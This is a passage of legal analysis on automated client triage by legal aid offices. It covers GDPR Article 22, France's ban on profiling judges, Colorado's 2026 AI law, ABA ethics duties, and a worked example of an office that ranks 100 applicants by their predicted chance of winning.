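Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automatically refusing a lawyer to someone who faces eviction or deportation probably has such an effect, although a clinic could argue that the person can still seek help elsewhere.

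There are three exceptions: the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or national or EU law authorises it. None suits a clinic well. A person desperate for a lawyer is hardly free to refuse consent, and a contract hardly requires such a decision when the clinic can choose its clients by other means. Where consent or a contract does justify the decision, the applicant can still ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result. The rule is stricter for sensitive data, which an asylum file nearly always contains because it describes a person's religion, politics or health.

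A decision can count as "solely" automated even if a person acts on the score. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a bank draws strongly on. The same reasoning could apply to a clinic that buys forecasts from a vendor and nearly always follows them. It could also apply to a clinic whose lawyers read only the files at the top of the list, because the clinic would be refusing everyone else on the score alone.

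In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make automated decisions easier to justify, so an office should check the current text before relying on it.

### France's ban on profiling judges

A French law of March 2019 forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges and court registry staff with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, upheld the ban the same month. It accepted that profiling judges could expose them to pressure and encourage litigants to seek out a favourable court.

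Under the French law, a clinic could still predict outcomes from the type of claim, the facts, the court and the lawyers, but not from a judge's name, past grant rate, last five decisions or biography. Replacing each judge's name with a code might not be enough, because using the code to predict a particular judge's rulings could still have the effect the law forbids. Zambrano's study of French custody rulings used pseudonyms for the judges to comply with privacy law, but a clinic forecasting a live case would need to know which judge was assigned to it.

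Such a ban would probably reduce accuracy only slightly in civil suits like those Lera and colleagues studied, but much more in asylum cases, where forecasts rely heavily on who the judge is.

France's ban also makes it harder to hold judges accountable. TRAC's tables of individual judges' denial rates are some of the best evidence that asylum outcomes depend on who hears the case, and publishing similar tables about named French judges would be a crime.

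### Colorado removes legal services from its law

Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026) explains that Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered decisions about legal services. The act required impact assessments and a risk-management programme. In 2025 legislators changed only its start date, postponing it to 30 June 2026, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. In May 2026, before the act took effect, they replaced it with a narrower law.

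The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to automated tools that materially influence a "consequential decision" in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, or essential government services and public benefits. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) confirms that legal services are no longer on this list, so a private clinic's choice of clients is very probably outside the law.

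A court is unlikely to accept that refusing to defend a tenant "relates to" her access to a lease, which is a covered area, because that reading would bring back much of what the legislature had just taken out. The argument for coverage is stronger for a public defender or a state-run legal aid programme, which could count as an essential government service. However, the bill does not define that phrase, and it applies only to a "person doing business in Colorado", which may not include a public agency.

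Any office the law covers must tell people beforehand that it uses such a tool. If the result is a refusal, the office has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. The person can then correct wrong personal data, though not the score itself, and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, must look at the primary evidence and must not simply defer to the software. The office must keep records for three years, but the law does not require it to audit the tool for bias.

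Thirty days is too long to wait with many legal problems. A tenant with a hearing in ten days could lose her home before learning that software had influenced the refusal.

The law also excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning. This exclusion might cover a points checklist like Lin and colleagues', even though a statistical model originally produced the points.

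Colorado's new AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Some details are still unsettled, including a draft rule on when to presume that a tool has influenced a decision, which Crenshaw (2026) opposes on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The state attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, has said he will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that they apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy act, which generally excludes nonprofit clinics.

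### What lawyers owe applicants and clients

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct, which states adopt with changes, and advisory opinions on how to apply them. Its Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, covers generative AI. The opinion does not cover conventional forecasting models, but the underlying rules apply to any tool.

Under the opinion, a competent lawyer must understand a tool's capabilities and limits reasonably well, though not as an expert, and check its output as carefully as the task demands. For a forecast, that should at least mean knowing the base rate, what the model counts as a win, and whether the developer tested it on cases later than those used to build it. Supervising lawyers must set clear policies and train their staff. Lawyers also need informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users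 type, and their duty of confidentiality extends to prospective clients.

Under the opinion, a lawyer who relies on generative AI to evaluate the likely outcome of a case must discuss this with the client if it will influence a significant decision. That duty applies within a representation, so an applicant whom the clinic turns away because of a forecast might not learn about it, though an accepted client might.

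Lawyers in private practice are mostly free to decline cases. Once they accept one, they owe competence and diligence regardless of its forecast score. Under a comment to the model rules, they must also limit their workload so that they can handle each matter competently. A clinic may put more hours into one client's case than another's, but it may not accept a client and then neglect her because her chances are poor.

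A public defender usually can't decline a client because the case looks weak. Under ABA Formal Opinion 06-441, excessive caseloads do not excuse public defenders from a lawyer's ordinary duties, and an office with too many cases should seek to transfer some or stop taking new ones. Under the ABA's standards for defence lawyers, strong prosecution evidence does not end the duty to investigate. Even a client with almost no chance at trial needs advice on a plea offer, and a good lawyer may greatly reduce the sentence. A forecast can help an office decide who gets an extra week of a senior lawyer's time, provided every client's case gets adequate work first.

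The Constitution protects low-scoring clients less than these rules do. Under *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), a person who challenges a conviction over poor legal work must show that the lawyer performed unreasonably and that there is a reasonable probability that better work would have changed the result. The second part is hardest to prove when the evidence looked overwhelming, and a model is likely to give those cases low scores, so an office could neglect these clients for years without courts overturning many convictions.

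American prosecutors have wide discretion over which cases to pursue, but the model rules of professional conduct forbid them to prosecute a charge they know lacks probable cause. A high predicted chance of conviction can't replace the prosecutor's judgment about probable cause.

### A legal aid office that ranks its applicants

Suppose a legal aid office has 100 applicants a month and 20 places. Software ranks them by their chance of winning. Lawyers read the top 30 files, choose 20 clients and send a standard refusal to everyone else. The office's duties depend on where it is and who runs it:

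| Office | Notice | Human review | Appeal | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity in the EU, now | How it uses personal data, and the logic of any automated refusal | Required for the 70 unread files unless an exception applies | Right to contest an automated refusal | Data protection impact assessment, if the risk to applicants is high |
| Public legal aid board in the EU, if high-risk, from December 2027 | Also that it uses a high-risk system | Also trained staff who can override the system | Also an explanation of the system's role | Also testing before sale, logs and a rights assessment |
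| Private charity in Colorado | None under the new law | None under the new law | Complaint procedure, if it has federal legal aid funding | None under the new law |
| Public office in Colorado, if covered, from January 2027 | Before use, and within 30 days of a refusal | On request, where commercially reasonable | Reconsideration, and correction of wrong data | No bias audit, but three years of records |

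In France, the office would also have to remove everything about individual judges from the model. The complaint procedure in the third row comes from the Legal Services Corporation, the main US funder of civil legal aid. Its regulations require the organisations it funds to let rejected applicants complain and speak to the director or a delegate. Anti-discrimination law applies in every row, whether or not an AI law does.

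The European charity has the most to change now, because it refuses 70 people a month based on a score alone. A lawyer with the authority to accept any of these applicants could spend 15 minutes on each file, which would take 17.5 hours a month. The charity would then have a much stronger case that the refusals were human decisions. It could also send each refusal within a day or two, with the reason and the names of other providers, so that a tenant with a hearing in ten days still has time to contact them.
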